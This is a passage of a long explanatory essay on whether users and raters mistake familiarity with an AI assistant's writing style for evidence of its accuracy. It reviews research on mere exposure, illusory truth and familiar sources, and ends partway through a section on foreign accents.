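# Can familiarity with an AI assistant's style be mistaken for evidence of its trustworthiness?

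## What would it mean to mistake familiarity for trustworthiness?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each have a recognisable style, which people who use one every day soon get to know. In other areas of life, people tend to like things they have met before and to believe statements they have heard before. Something similar may happen with an assistant's style. If so, users may trust an answer more, and the people who grade answers for the developers may score it higher, simply because it sounds like earlier ones.

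In a hypothetical case, a letting agent has used the same assistant for a year, in several hundred conversations about letters to tenants, spreadsheet formulas, awkward emails and the occasional point of law. One afternoon she asks how much notice she must give a tenant in a region where she has just started working. Like nearly all the earlier answers, this one has a one-sentence summary, a few short points and an offer to draft the letter. It gives the notice period as two months, but the law there requires three. She sends the letter without looking up the rule.

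Many people are in her position. In *Human Purpose in Peril*, an Elon University poll, Rainie and Anderson (2026) found that 65% of US adults had used a language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025.

She mistook familiarity for trustworthiness only if she skipped the check because the answer reassured her by sounding like the hundreds before it. She may instead have been in a hurry, remembered that the assistant had been right about the law before, or simply enjoyed its brisk style.

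### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

The standard definition of trust in this field comes from engineering. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of how people work with autopilots, navigation systems and industrial controllers, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person could be let down. Reliance is what the person then does. The letting agent relies on the assistant by copying "two months" into the letter without opening the statute. Trustworthiness is how far the assistant deserves trust on the task in hand, which for a question of law depends mainly on its accuracy and honesty.

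*Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes how trustworthy a system is from how trustworthy people perceive it to be. People form this perception from limited cues, often automatically, and irrelevant features such as a person's good looks can mislead them. An assistant's manner could easily be such a cue.

Trust, reliance and trustworthiness can each change without the others changing. Suppose the developer replaces the model with one that is worse at law but writes in the same way. The assistant is now less trustworthy, but the agent doesn't notice, so she trusts and relies on it as before. Suppose instead that she reads about a lawyer who cited invented cases. She then trusts the assistant less, although it is as accurate as before. If she has twenty letters to send by five o'clock, she may still keep copying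 its answers.

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveyed more than 49,000 developers and reported in *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) that use of AI tools was rising while trust in them fell. According to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026), 84% used the tools or planned to, up from 76% a year earlier, yet 46% distrusted their accuracy and only 33% trusted it. Use is a loose measure of reliance, since a developer can work with an assistant all day and test every line it writes. Everett and colleagues describe a cross-cultural study with a closer measure, in which participants said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones but changed their judgements by similar amounts on the advice of either.

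Calibration is the match between how much people trust or rely on a source and how reliable it is. Lee and See draw it as a diagonal on a graph of trust against capability, with overtrust above the line and distrust below. They also describe resolution, which is how finely a person's trust follows differences in capability, and functional specificity, which is how far the person attaches trust to particular functions of a machine. Both matter for the letting agent. Suppose the assistant answers nineteen in twenty of her questions correctly, and she trusts it about that much. Her calibration is excellent on average, but if nearly all the errors concern local law, and she trusts it as much there as on spreadsheet formulas, she overtrusts it in the one area where an error can lead to a dispute. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a study of how learning about a model's limitations affects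 lay users, accordingly emphasises recognising and adapting to situations of low reliability, rather than average levels of trust.

People can also trust an assistant the right amount for the wrong reason. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) counts trust as warranted only when the system's trustworthiness caused it. If someone trusts an accurate assistant because its answers sound familiar, their trust is well calibrated but unwarranted, and it won't adjust if the assistant's accuracy changes while its style stays the same. Mistaking familiarity for trustworthiness therefore means basing trust on a familiar style instead of evidence of accuracy.

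### What hundreds of conversations leave behind

After a year, the letting agent knows the style of the assistant's answers, meaning their wording, tone, layout and usual length rather than their claims. This is familiarity, the sense of having met something before, and people can have it without remembering where they met the thing or how it performed. She also knows part of the assistant's track record, its history of right and wrong answers. She probably likes the style too, though she might have liked it just as much on the first day.

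Only the track record bears directly on accuracy. If she has checked forty answers about tenancy and found them all correct, she has evidence that the assistant is reliable on tenancy. The opening summary and the offer to draft a letter accompany right and wrong answers alike, so neither recognising nor liking them helps her tell whether an answer is right. Familiarity may still be some indirect evidence, for instance if she would probably have stopped using an assistant that kept failing her. But repeated contact can also make a style feel easier to read, and a reader may mistake that ease for a sign of truth, an error psychologists call misattribution.

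Her knowledge of the assistant's track record also has more gaps than she realizes. She finds out within seconds if a spreadsheet formula is broken, but she may not learn that a notice period was wrong until months later, if ever. Until then, she remembers the answer as one more that caused no trouble.

In *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust*, the sociologist Niklas Luhmann (2000) distinguished familiarity from trust. He held that familiarity comes with living in the world, while "trust is a solution for specific problems of risk". People need a familiar world in which to build trust, but familiarity alone does not produce it. Luhmann used "confidence" for expectations that people hold without considering any alternative, as when they leave home each morning without a weapon. In her first month, the letting agent trusted the assistant in Luhmann's sense, because she considered each time whether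 to check. A year later, checking no longer occurs to her, and her attitude is closer to confidence. Lee and See's definition of trust covers both attitudes.

In ordinary use, familiarity, track record and liking grow together, which makes their effects on trust hard to separate in surveys. Bouyzourn and Birch (2025), in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, surveyed 115 students at the University of Edinburgh. Those who used ChatGPT more than once a week rated their trust in it at 3.43 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.85 for the rest. Students who called themselves highly familiar with language models trusted it no more than the others did (3.21 compared with 3.25). Neither comparison is strong evidence about whether familiarity with ChatGPT's style increases trust. Frequent users may use it more because they already trust it, and someone can know a lot about language models without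 being familiar with ChatGPT's style.

The four interviews that accompanied the survey are more revealing. A computer science undergraduate trusted ChatGPT more after checking its answers and finding them accurate or nearly accurate. A postgraduate trusted it less after looking up references and finding that they didn't exist. Both judged it by its track record. A modern languages student enjoyed the fluent prose at first but later found it shallow: "It just uses the same sentence structures over and over." Getting to know the style seems to have lowered her opinion of it.

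### Why an assistant has a style at all

Developers first train a base model on an enormous body of text, so that it can continue almost any document in almost any voice. They then turn it into an assistant through post-training. In one stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from examples of good answers. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, describes another stage, in which the model learns from which answers a person prefers. Often a reward model, trained to predict those preferences, rates the answers instead of a person.

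Training can turn people's slight preferences into a model's habits. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, had two versions of Meta's Llama model, one before post-training and one after, continue the same scientific abstracts. Use of "nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4 times per million words. They then asked people to choose between pairs of abstracts of matched length and similar content, one of which contained more of the words that post-training had boosted. Participants chose that version 52.4% of the time. So small a preference would be hard to notice in a single comparison, but Juzek and Ward argue that it becomes entrenched when training draws on a great many. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) similarly argues that training selects for headings, lists and bold type because raters tend to reward clearly organised prose.

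Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, measured how much of the recognisable style comes from post-training. They gave base and post-trained versions of the same models identical human-written openings in five kinds of writing, from scientific abstracts to fiction, and matched the continuations for length. Pangram, a commercial detector of AI text, flagged 98.5% of the post-trained continuations and 9.2% of the base ones. Post-training also narrows the range of styles. In *Narrative Flattening* (2026), stylistic variation between stories fell from about six times the human level in the base model to roughly half the human level after the last stage. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, found that stories from two small open model families grew more predictable from stage to stage.

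Assistants from different developers have different styles. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier on answers from five assistants, and it identified the source of new answers 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In a similar test on four smaller models, accuracy stayed above 91% even when the models were told to write one short paragraph or plain text without formatting. It also stayed at 88% or better when the classifier was tested on answers to a different collection of prompts, which suggests that the style persists across subjects. Base models also differ from one another, though less, so post-training probably increases differences that already exist.

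An assistant's voice is a poor guide even to which model is answering. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked leading models to say who wrote a single text. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. But it never named the exact version for any of the 24 models released in 2026, and the strongest detectors tended to name an older model from the same company. Those detectors also attributed nearly all the texts by Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to Claude. A familiar voice can therefore carry over to a newer model or appear in a competitor's product. These results show what models can recognize, and people may notice much less.

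Some habits of style do relate to accuracy, and recognizing them is useful to a reader. The detectors in the same study said that GPT's news articles noted gaps in the evidence and that Gemini's contained invented named sources and quotations. Hedging, though, helps a reader judge accuracy only if the assistant hedges doubtful answers more often than sound ones.

Post-training can give an answer on tenancy law the same neat summary as an answer on spreadsheets, but the model's knowledge of each subject depends on what it has learned about it. So the assistant's style stays the same even on subjects where it is weak. None of these studies separated correct texts from incorrect ones, so it remains an inference, though a modest one, that the style also stays the same whether an answer is right or wrong.

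### Two claims that experiments can test

According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), researchers typically check whether trust is appropriate by varying how trustworthy a tool is and measuring how much people rely on it. To test for the letting agent's mistake, they would need to keep trustworthiness constant and vary people's exposure to the tool.

The first claim is that exposure to a style raises users' trust even when accuracy stays the same. Experimenters could test this by accustoming half the participants to style A and half to style B, then showing everyone new, equally accurate answers in both. If each group trusts its own style more, a general liking for A or B cannot explain the result. Track record still might explain it, because people who practise with A also learn how often A is right. The experimenters must therefore either tell everyone the same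 accuracy figure for both styles or familiarise people with a style through material that has no right answers, such as small talk. The claim fails if both groups then trust the two styles equally, or trust the practised one less, as the modern languages student might. It also fails if both groups favour A by the same margin, which would suggest a general liking for A.

The second claim is that exposure to a style leads raters, the people who score or compare answers for training and evaluation, to score answers in that style higher when quality is held fixed. Researchers could test this by giving the same answers, with their quality settled by experts or an answer key, to raters who have seen a great deal of the style and to raters who have seen little. Equal scores from the two groups, or lower scores from the experienced raters, would count against the claim. Juzek and Ward's 52.4% cannot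 settle this because they varied the words and not the raters' exposure to them.

Either claim could be true without the other. A rater usually compares two answers under instructions and has no stake in either, while the letting agent reads one answer and acts on it. A bias among raters would affect more people, though, because training on their preferences shapes the answers every user of the model gets.

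A finding of no difference counts against either claim only if the study was large enough to detect a difference. For a choice between two equally attractive options, the standard error of the observed share is √(0.25/n), where n is the number of independent ratings. Juzek and Ward had 4,039 ratings, which gives a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points, small enough to detect a lean of 2.4 points from an even split. With 100 ratings, the standard error would be 5 points, and a lean of that size would be indistinguishable from chance variation.

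## Why does repetition make things seem more likeable and more true?

Psychologists began studying repetition decades before AI assistants existed, by varying how often people encountered something while keeping everything else about it the same. In the mere-exposure effect, people come to like something more after repeated contact with it, without any reward or new information. In the illusory truth effect, people tend to rate repeated statements as truer than new ones. Both effects are modest on average, and psychologists still disagree about what causes them.

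### Liking what one has met before

*Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* (1968), by the psychologist Robert Zajonc, begins with a newspaper story about a student who attended a class at Oregon State University for two months inside a big black bag. The other students were hostile at first, then curious, and finally friendly. Sharing a classroom for two months involves much more than seeing someone, and Zajonc wanted to know whether seeing something repeatedly is enough to make people like it. By "mere" exposure he meant only that a person is in a position to perceive the thing.

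His first experiment used twelve seven-letter nonsense words, such as "afworbu" and "zabulon". Each of the 72 participants saw ten of them on cards, for about two seconds at a time, and read them aloud. Two words appeared once, two appeared twice, and the others appeared five, ten or 25 times. Zajonc then told the participants the words were Turkish adjectives and asked them to guess how good each word's meaning was, on a scale from 0 to 6, including the two words they had not seen.

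Zajonc varied which words each person saw most often, so that across all participants every word appeared equally often at each frequency. The result therefore could not come from some words sounding more pleasant than others. Each of the twelve words got better ratings from people who had seen it at least five times than from people who had seen it at most twice. If repetition had no effect and each word were equally likely to be rated higher by either group, all twelve would get better ratings from the people who had seen them more often in about one in 4,000 experiments (½¹² ≈ 0.00024).

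Words also get easier to say with practice, so Zajonc repeated the experiment with Chinese-style characters that people only looked at. Eleven of the twelve characters showed the effect. He then showed participants yearbook photographs of male students and asked how much they might like each man. Nine of the twelve photographs showed the effect.

Ratings of the words and the characters rose with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so going from one exposure to ten added about as much as going from ten to a hundred. Zajonc used this to explain why another team had found no effect with ordinary English words. A reader who has already seen a word a thousand times will hardly change her view of it after seeing it ten more times. If liking for an assistant's style followed the same curve, the letting agent would have developed most of hers in the first few weeks.

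Later reviews confirmed the effect but found that more exposure doesn't always mean more liking. Robert Bornstein's 1989 meta-analysis, which pooled two decades of studies, found an average correlation of 0.26 between exposure and liking, roughly equivalent to a difference in liking of half a standard deviation between familiar and unfamiliar items. Montoya, Horton and colleagues (2017), in *A re-examination of the mere exposure effect*, fitted 268 curves from 81 articles and found that liking typically rises and then falls as exposures accumulate. The fall appeared for things people saw but not for things they heard.

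How many repetitions it takes for the effect to peak depends on the material. According to *Headlines win elections*, an experiment with fictitious news media, about ten presentations tend to produce a reliable effect, and for some materials the effect reverses, especially after 30 or more. The experimenters chose 40 presentations to make the test hard, and exposure still altered how people voted. Some studies find no effect, including one on faces covered in *The Psychologist*, the magazine of the British Psychological Society. The researchers were "disappointed" and suggested that participants may not want to say they like or dislike a person because of a face.

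A two-factor model, summarised in *The Influence of Art Expertise and Training on Emotion and Preference Ratings*, offers one explanation of the fall in liking. A viewer first learns that the new thing is harmless, which is pleasant, and later grows bored with it. People may get bored sooner with simple things because they learn them faster. The modern languages student who tired of ChatGPT's prose may have been on the downward part of the curve. These studies can't show where she was on it, because most of them present all the exposures in one short session, while a year of ordinary use spreads them out.

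### Believing what one has heard before

In 1977 Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino asked people to rate how true a list of plausible statements was. Some were true (lithium is the lightest metal) and others were false (the capybara is the largest marsupial). Two and four weeks later, the participants rated further lists that mixed old statements with new ones. Hassan and Barber (2021) recount in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* that ratings of the repeated statements rose from session to session, by as much for the false ones as for the true.

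Alice Dechêne and colleagues pooled 51 such studies in 2010. People rated repeated statements 0.53 standard deviations truer than new ones in the same test. When the researchers compared ratings of the same statement before and after repetition, the difference was 0.39. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) covered 182 studies and 31,184 participants. An earlier review had found that 96% of the literature reported significant results, which gave the team reason to suspect that small studies without an effect had gone unpublished. After correcting for this, they estimated the effect at 0.37. With a difference of that size, a randomly chosen repeated statement would be rated truer than a randomly chosen new one about 60% of the time.

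Hassan and Barber tested the effect of many more repetitions. In their first experiment, 51 people rated how interesting they found trivia statements, each shown one to nine times. A week later they rated the old statements 4.49 for truth on a six-point scale, against 3.76 for new ones. A second experiment went up to 27 repetitions. Truth ratings kept rising, but by smaller and smaller amounts, and the second exposure produced the largest increase. Every statement in these experiments was true, so repetition made the participants' beliefs more accurate, even though being repeated had nothing to do with being true. Similarly, a user may trust a good assistant because its answers sound familiar, which is unrelated to whether they are accurate.

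Knowing the right answer gives surprisingly little protection against the effect of repetition. Lisa Fazio and colleagues found in 2015 that repetition raised truth ratings even for statements that contradicted what participants already knew, such as the claim that the leopard is the fastest land animal. A higher rating is not the same as belief, since someone who knows about cheetahs can move from "certainly false" to "probably false" and still count towards the effect. It is less clear whether repetition works on extremely implausible statements. Ye and colleagues conclude that it does not do so reliably, while Hassan and Barber cite evidence that it works even on the claim that the earth is a perfect square.

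Remembering that a statement came from a bad source helps somewhat more. *The Impact of Repetition-Induced Familiarity on Agreement With Weak and Strong Arguments* (Moons, Mackie and Garcia-Marques, 2009) describes a 1992 experiment by Ian Begg, Ann Anas and Suzanne Farinacci in which participants heard statements from a man who always lied and a woman who always told the truth. Later they judged the statements without being reminded who had read each one. When they remembered the speaker, they rated the man's statements as less true than the woman's. But they still rated his statements as truer than ones they had never heard.

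The design makes it possible to separate memory of the speaker from familiarity with the statement, because the two agree in the woman's case and conflict in the man's. Let M be the chance that a listener remembers the speaker, and F the chance that, failing this, the statement feels familiar enough to call true. Then:

- P("true" | the woman read it) = M + F(1 − M)
- P("true" | the man read it) = F(1 − M)

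Subtracting the second line from the first gives M, and dividing the second by 1 − M gives F. If listeners called 70% of the woman's statements true and 50% of the man's (invented figures), M would be 0.20 and F would be 0.50/0.80, or about 0.63. The calculation assumes that memory and familiarity work independently. Psychologists call this method process dissociation, and Moons and colleagues later applied it to arguments.

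### How ease could turn into liking or belief

The usual explanation of both effects starts from processing fluency, which is how easy something feels to perceive, read or understand. Suppose someone reads that a giraffe's gestation period is 425 days, and reads it again a week later. The first reading has left a trace in memory, so the second is quicker and easier. This ease is faintly pleasant. *Stimulus Threat and Exposure Context Modulate the Effect of Mere Exposure* cites evidence for this from people's own reports and from recordings of their facial muscles. The reader notices the feeling but not where it came from. She takes it as a sign of truth if she is deciding whether the sentence is true, and as liking if she is deciding whether she likes it.

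In the last step, people misattribute the ease that comes from repetition to the truth or appeal of what they are reading. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* explains that this happens so readily because people are more sensitive to their feelings than to what caused them. Ease can still be a reasonable cue, since a coherent argument is also easier to follow than a muddled one.

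Several findings fit this account of the truth effect. Even without repetition, people rate statements as truer when the print is easier to read. Repeating only part of a statement can also be enough. Moons and colleagues mention a claim that the Statue of Liberty's raised arm is 42 feet long, which seemed truer to people who had earlier seen only the words "Statue of Liberty". Most tellingly, Ye and colleagues report that the effect can reverse when experimenters teach people to associate ease with falsehood. This suggests that ease is a neutral signal whose meaning people learn.

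Zajonc suggested a simpler explanation for liking, in which a new thing provokes wariness that fades with each encounter if nothing bad happens. The animal's attitude improves without any judgement about where a feeling came from. As an example of this wariness, he described the zoologist Konrad Lorenz's young ravens, which flew up to a perch and stared at an unfamiliar object for hours before going near it. In a fourth experiment, he measured participants' skin conductance, which rises with arousal, while they looked at the nonsense words. Their reactions to a word shrank over the first seven or eight exposures and then levelled off.

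The two accounts make different predictions about awareness. If liking comes from misattribution, it should weaken when people can see that repetition is what makes the thing feel easy, because they can then discount the feeling. On Zajonc's account, liking needs no judgement, so there is nothing to discount. Bornstein's meta-analysis seemed to favour misattribution. *Stimulus Recognition and the Mere Exposure Effect* (Bornstein and D'Agostino, 1992) notes that the effect was substantially larger for things people had perceived without awareness. But those exposures had also been much shorter, and short exposures produce larger effects anyway. *Exposure Is Not Enough* made the durations equal and found the effect only with awareness. This undercuts the best evidence that misattribution explains liking, but it doesn't vindicate Zajonc, since an effect that needs no judgement might have been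 expected to survive without awareness.

The accounts also differ over what else repetition should change. Fading wariness should make people feel warmer towards a thing, but it gives them no particular reason to think a statement more accurate. A misattributed feeling can influence whatever judgment people are making, so misattribution better explains illusory truth. Fading wariness better explains why the mere-exposure effect seems especially strong in anxious people, although the evidence for that pattern is mixed. The cause of the mere-exposure effect is still open, and Montoya and colleagues concluded that no existing model adequately explains the rise and fall they found.

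Someone who uses an assistant every day may trust its answers because she mistakes the ease of reading them for a sign that they are reliable. She could in principle correct for this once she realised that the ease came from habit. But if she has simply lost her wariness, knowing why may not bring it back.

### Reading familiar messages less carefully

Familiarity may also make readers pay less attention to whether the content is any good. Psychologists test for this attention by giving some people strong arguments for a position and others weak ones. If the strong arguments persuade much better, people must have been weighing them, but if both persuade equally, they probably weren't.

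In *The Feeling of Familiarity as a Regulator of Persuasive Processing*, Garcia-Marques and Mackie (2001) had Californian students read a message against government controls on acid rain, an issue in which they had no strong personal stake. In the first experiment, some students first heard the message up to four times while rating features such as the pitch of the voice. Strong arguments persuaded students new to the message more than weak ones did, but a single earlier hearing removed this difference. However, the statistical support was thin, and the rating task itself might have trained students to attend to superficial features.

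The second experiment dealt with that objection. About half of the 203 students heard the acid-rain message as background noise while they concentrated on forming an opinion about a different text, on weight-loss centres. Everyone then read the acid-rain message and gave an opinion, which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 10. Among students new to the message, agreement averaged 4.51 after strong arguments and 3.57 after weak ones. Among those who had overheard it, the averages were 4.47 and 4.45. Overhearing the message barely changed agreement with the strong arguments, but it raised agreement with the weak ones to about the same level. The students who had overheard the message did not skip the text, since they spent 1.04 minutes on it, compared with 1.14 for the others.

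An earlier experiment, by John Cacioppo and Richard Petty in 1989, had found the opposite. Students were better at telling strong arguments from weak ones after hearing a message three times. The message proposed a compulsory final exam at the students' own university, and in *The Effects of Personal Relevance and Repetition on Persuasive Processing* (2004), Claypool, Mackie and colleagues suspected that its relevance to them explained the result. They played an exam message once or three times, and described it either as a faculty proposal that might be broadcast on campus or as the work of high-school pupils for a psychology experiment. Repetition made participants better at telling strong arguments from weak ones when the message seemed relevant to them and worse when it didn't, although the second effect fell just short of statistical significance.

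In a second experiment, researchers told students that the exam would start either next year or in ten years, long after they would have graduated. Repetition again blurred the distinction between weak and strong arguments for the ten-year group, who had little at stake, but it did not significantly sharpen it for the next-year group. Among students in the ten-year group who read weak arguments, the more familiar the message felt, the more it persuaded them. That analysis included only 18 people, so it is suggestive at most.

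Moons and colleagues tested whether repeating an argument increases agreement with it. In their first experiment, 39 students saw arguments for an exam, either at their own university or at a distant one. They then rated their agreement with arguments they had seen once and with new ones, on a seven-point scale. Students with nothing at stake agreed more with repeated arguments than with new ones (4.57 against 3.78), whether the arguments were strong or weak. Among students who expected to sit the exam, repetition increased agreement only with strong arguments (from 4.32 to 5.17). Their agreement with weak arguments barely changed (3.34 for new ones, 3.20 for repeated ones).

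Even the students with nothing at stake preferred strong arguments to weak ones by a wide margin, 5.01 to 3.34. Repetition helped both kinds equally and did not stop the students from telling them apart. Garcia-Marques and Mackie's result, in which the distinction disappeared, may therefore be an extreme case.

In their second experiment, Moons and colleagues used process dissociation to see what motivation changes. Having a personal stake doubled the estimate of how much students weighed the content (M), from 0.16 to 0.32. Repetition raised the estimate of familiarity's pull (F) from 0.56 to 0.67, whether or not students had a stake. So motivation seems to leave the pull of familiarity in place and bring in a second influence, the quality of the argument, which can outweigh it.

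The letting agent cares whether her letter is legally correct, but that would help her find the mistake only if it made her check the statute. The weak arguments in these experiments looked weak to anyone who thought about them, whereas "two months" looks as plausible as "three months" however carefully she reads it.

### The same message or the same manner

Each of these experiments repeated a particular word, face, statement or whole argument. An assistant repeats a style, but the claims it makes are usually new. The letting agent, for example, knew the layout of the assistant's answers well, but the notice period was new to her.

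Whether a familiar style could make a new claim seem truer depends on why repetition works. Ye and colleagues describe an alternative to the fluency account, called referential theory, in which repeating a statement strengthens the links between its ideas in memory, and this coherence makes it seem truer. Some researchers in this tradition argue that the effect appears only if the repeated statement keeps the same meaning. If they are right, a familiar layout could not make a new claim about tenancy law seem truer. Under the fluency account it could, because the ease of reading a familiar layout might make the claim seem truer, as the ease of reading clear print does. Even then, the effect would probably be weaker than that of repeating the claim itself, since word-for-word repetition seems to produce the strongest illusions of truth.

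The experiments on scrutiny resemble the use of an AI assistant even less. The students who read the acid-rain message carelessly had seen its arguments before, so they had some reason to think they already knew what it said. A user may feel the same way about a new answer in a familiar format, but she has no such reason because only the format is familiar.

Linguists have come closer to testing the effect of a repeated form by having people rate the same types of grammatical construction many times. In the three experiments in *Middle ratings rise regardless of grammatical construction*, ratings rose early by about half a point on a seven-point scale, then levelled off well below the top. Participants judged how well formed the sentences sounded, which is different from judging whether an answer is right.

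## Is a familiar speaker believed more?

An assistant keeps the same style while saying new things, so the closest human parallel is someone we have met before telling us something new. In some experiments, psychologists showed people a face before they read an essay by that person. In others, they accustomed listeners to a foreign accent before asking them to judge new statements spoken in it. Early results from both suggested that familiarity raises belief. But the face experiments are small and come mostly from one team, and the closest attempt to repeat the accent result found no effect.

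### A face seen before

*Prior Source Exposure and Persuasion* (Weisbuch, Mackie and Garcia-Marques, 2003) tested whether people find someone's arguments more persuasive just because they have seen that person before. Female students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, watched a series of 19 photographs of women's faces, each shown for one second. They then read a 200-word essay in favour of raising taxes to repair freeways, with a small photograph of its author in the corner. Some students had seen the author's face four times in the series. Others had seen it four times subliminally, for 23 milliseconds at a time and hidden between other faces, and the rest had never seen it.

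Among the 105 students in the analysis, agreement with the essay averaged 3.37 on a seven-point scale for those who had not seen the author's face before, 4.18 for those who had seen it openly four times, and 4.19 for those who had been shown it subliminally four times. Assuming the groups were of equal size, the advantage of about 0.8 points is roughly half a standard deviation.

Half of the students read strong arguments, such as that a tax rise now would avert a larger one in about seven years, and half read weak ones, such as that repairs would make the freeways less ugly. Strong arguments persuaded much better than weak ones in every group, so the students were reading with some care. The advantage of a familiar face did not depend detectably on which arguments they read. In the acid-rain experiments, Garcia-Marques and Mackie had found that a familiar message stopped students from telling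 good arguments from bad. Here, the author's familiarity seems to have added some agreement whether her arguments were strong or weak. Students who had openly seen her face also rated her weak arguments as considerably more valid than other students did (6.94 compared with 4.05 for those new to her), although still less valid than strong ones.

Weisbuch and colleagues also examined whether attractiveness helped explain the effect of open exposure. Students who had knowingly seen the author rated her as more attractive (5.00 compared with 4.29), and students who found her more attractive agreed with her more. In a mediation analysis, accounting for attractiveness reduced the coefficient linking exposure to agreement from 0.25 to 0.12, which suggests that about half of the effect came from finding her more attractive. However, the students stated their agreement before they rated her looks,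 so some may have found her more attractive because they agreed with her.

After subliminal exposure, agreement rose just as much, but the author did not seem reliably more attractive (4.58). The researchers concluded that these students mistook their pleasant reaction to the face for agreement with the essay because they didn't know they had seen the face before.

### Remembering the earlier meeting

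People who use an assistant every day know they have used it before, and a second experiment in the same paper suggests that this knowledge might protect them. Another 43 women followed the same procedure with the weak essay, but right after reading it they had to say whether the author's photograph had been among the faces. This time, students who had consciously seen her photograph agreed with her hardly more than those who had never been shown it (3.06 compared with 2.83), and they no longer found her more attractive. Agreement after subliminal exposure was still high, at 4.13.

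According to the researchers, the question reminded students why the face felt familiar, so they discounted the feeling. Students who had seen her subliminally didn't remember seeing her, so they saw no reason to discount it.

This result is much less certain than it looks. The published statistics imply a margin of error of more than one point either way on the difference between 3.06 and 2.83, so there could still have been an advantage as large as the one in the first experiment. Every student in this experiment was asked the question, so the claim that the question removed the effect depends on comparing two separate experiments. The question also confused people, since 59% of the students who had never seen the author said they had.

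Weisbuch and Mackie (2009) developed the explanation in *False fame, perceptual clarity, or persuasion?*, proposing that people look for a single cause of the ease they feel when they see a face again. If they attribute that ease to having seen the face before, or to something else such as a sharp photograph or the author's fame, it should not make the message more convincing. The paper's three experiments all used subliminal exposure and tested the alternatives to memory, but did not test memory again.

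In the first, 55 women rated the strength of the weak essay's arguments. Those who had seen the author's face subliminally gave higher ratings than those who hadn't (3.33 compared with 2.36), though the difference was not statistically significant. Other participants judged whether the photograph was in focus before they rated the arguments. Exposure made the photograph seem sharper to them but did not make the arguments seem stronger.

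The second experiment, with 70 women, measured agreement and appeared to confirm this. Exposure raised agreement from 2.36 to 3.77 among women who answered no question beforehand, but not among those who judged the photograph's focus. But the averages don't fit the explanation very well. If judging the focus had stopped the feeling of ease from raising agreement, exposed women who judged it should have agreed less than exposed women who didn't. The two groups agreed about equally (3.75 and 3.77). The effect of exposure disappeared because the question somehow raised agreement among women who had never seen the face, from 2.36 to 4.46.

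In the third experiment, 40 women read the strong essay, and exposure made its author more persuasive and made her look slightly more famous. Among the exposed women, those who thought the author more famous tended to agree with her less (a correlation of −0.48). This is consistent with each person settling on a single explanation for the familiarity, but the correlation comes from only 25 women.

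Weisbuch and Mackie advised advertisers to hire "forgotten spokespersons", such as actors who had been extras in popular television programmes. They described familiar speakers as not especially persuasive when people can recall the earlier contact, which goes further than the 2003 results allow. In a pilot test for that study, students who had openly seen the face four times remembered seeing it 3.6 times on average. Students in the first experiment presumably remembered it too, and the person shown still persuaded them. The only thing that may have protected students was having to think about the earlier contact just before giving an opinion, not merely being able to remember it.

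The letting agent is in a similar position. If asked, she would say at once that she had used the assistant hundreds of times. But nobody asks her as she reads about notice periods, and she can know she has used it often without noticing that this is why the answer reads easily. So the findings are less reassuring for everyday users than they first seem. They also suggest that familiarity with a known source works partly through liking, which makes its effect harder to separate from that of enjoying an assistant's style.

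Unlabelled AI text is a closer parallel to a forgotten face. Someone who uses one assistant every day may read a company's web page or a colleague's memo that the same assistant wrote, and find it unusually easy to agree with, without recognising the style. If Weisbuch and colleagues are right, readers would find it hardest to correct for familiarity in such cases. This is an extrapolation from faces, because the experiments did not test familiar writing styles.

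### How far to trust the effect of a familiar source

All five experiments used female students and the same proposal about road taxes, and two of the three original researchers ran the later ones. The experiments usually measured agreement with a policy, which is a matter of opinion, whereas a notice period is a matter of fact. Weisbuch and colleagues said that others should repeat the work with different speakers and issues. They could point to one earlier result by a different team. In 1987, Robert Bornstein, Dean Leone and Donna Galley asked participants to settle a trivial disagreement between two people who secretly worked for the experimenters. Participants tended to side with the one whose face they had seen subliminally, but didn't report liking that person more.

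More recent work has larger samples but tests something slightly different. *Repeating Statements Increases Source Credibility* (Mattavelli, Brambilla and Unkelbach, 2025) reports four preregistered experiments. Participants first rated the truth of repeated and unrepeated statements paired with different people. They then judged new statements from the same people, and gave more credit to the people earlier paired with repeated statements. In an experiment with 180 participants, this effect did not appear when people had not rated truth in the first stage. In the last and largest experiment, with 435, it appeared whatever task people did in that stage.

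In these experiments, familiar statements seem to make the person who said them more credible, which then makes that person's new claims more credible. An assistant could gain credibility this way if it often told users things they had heard before, but repeating its layout would not be enough. The experiments do at least show credibility carrying over to claims people had never heard, which the studies of repeated statements could not show.

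People can also trust a source more because it is easy to process, even if they have never met it. According to Nieman Lab (2020), people are more likely to accept a claim when its source's name is easy to pronounce, and buyers trust an eBay seller more when the username is easy to say. If a detail as small as a name can affect belief, a person's way of speaking might affect it more.

### An accent that becomes easier to follow

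Listeners find foreign-accented speech harder to process even when they understand every word. Lev-Ari and Keysar (2010), in *Why don't we believe non-native speakers?*, tested whether this difficulty makes the speech less believable. They played trivia statements such as "A giraffe can go without water longer than a camel can" to 28 native speakers of American English, who marked each one on a 14-centimetre line from "definitely false" to "definitely true". The marks averaged 7.59 cm for statements spoken by native speakers, 6.95 cm for those spoken with a mild accent and 6.84 cm for those spoken with a heavy accent.

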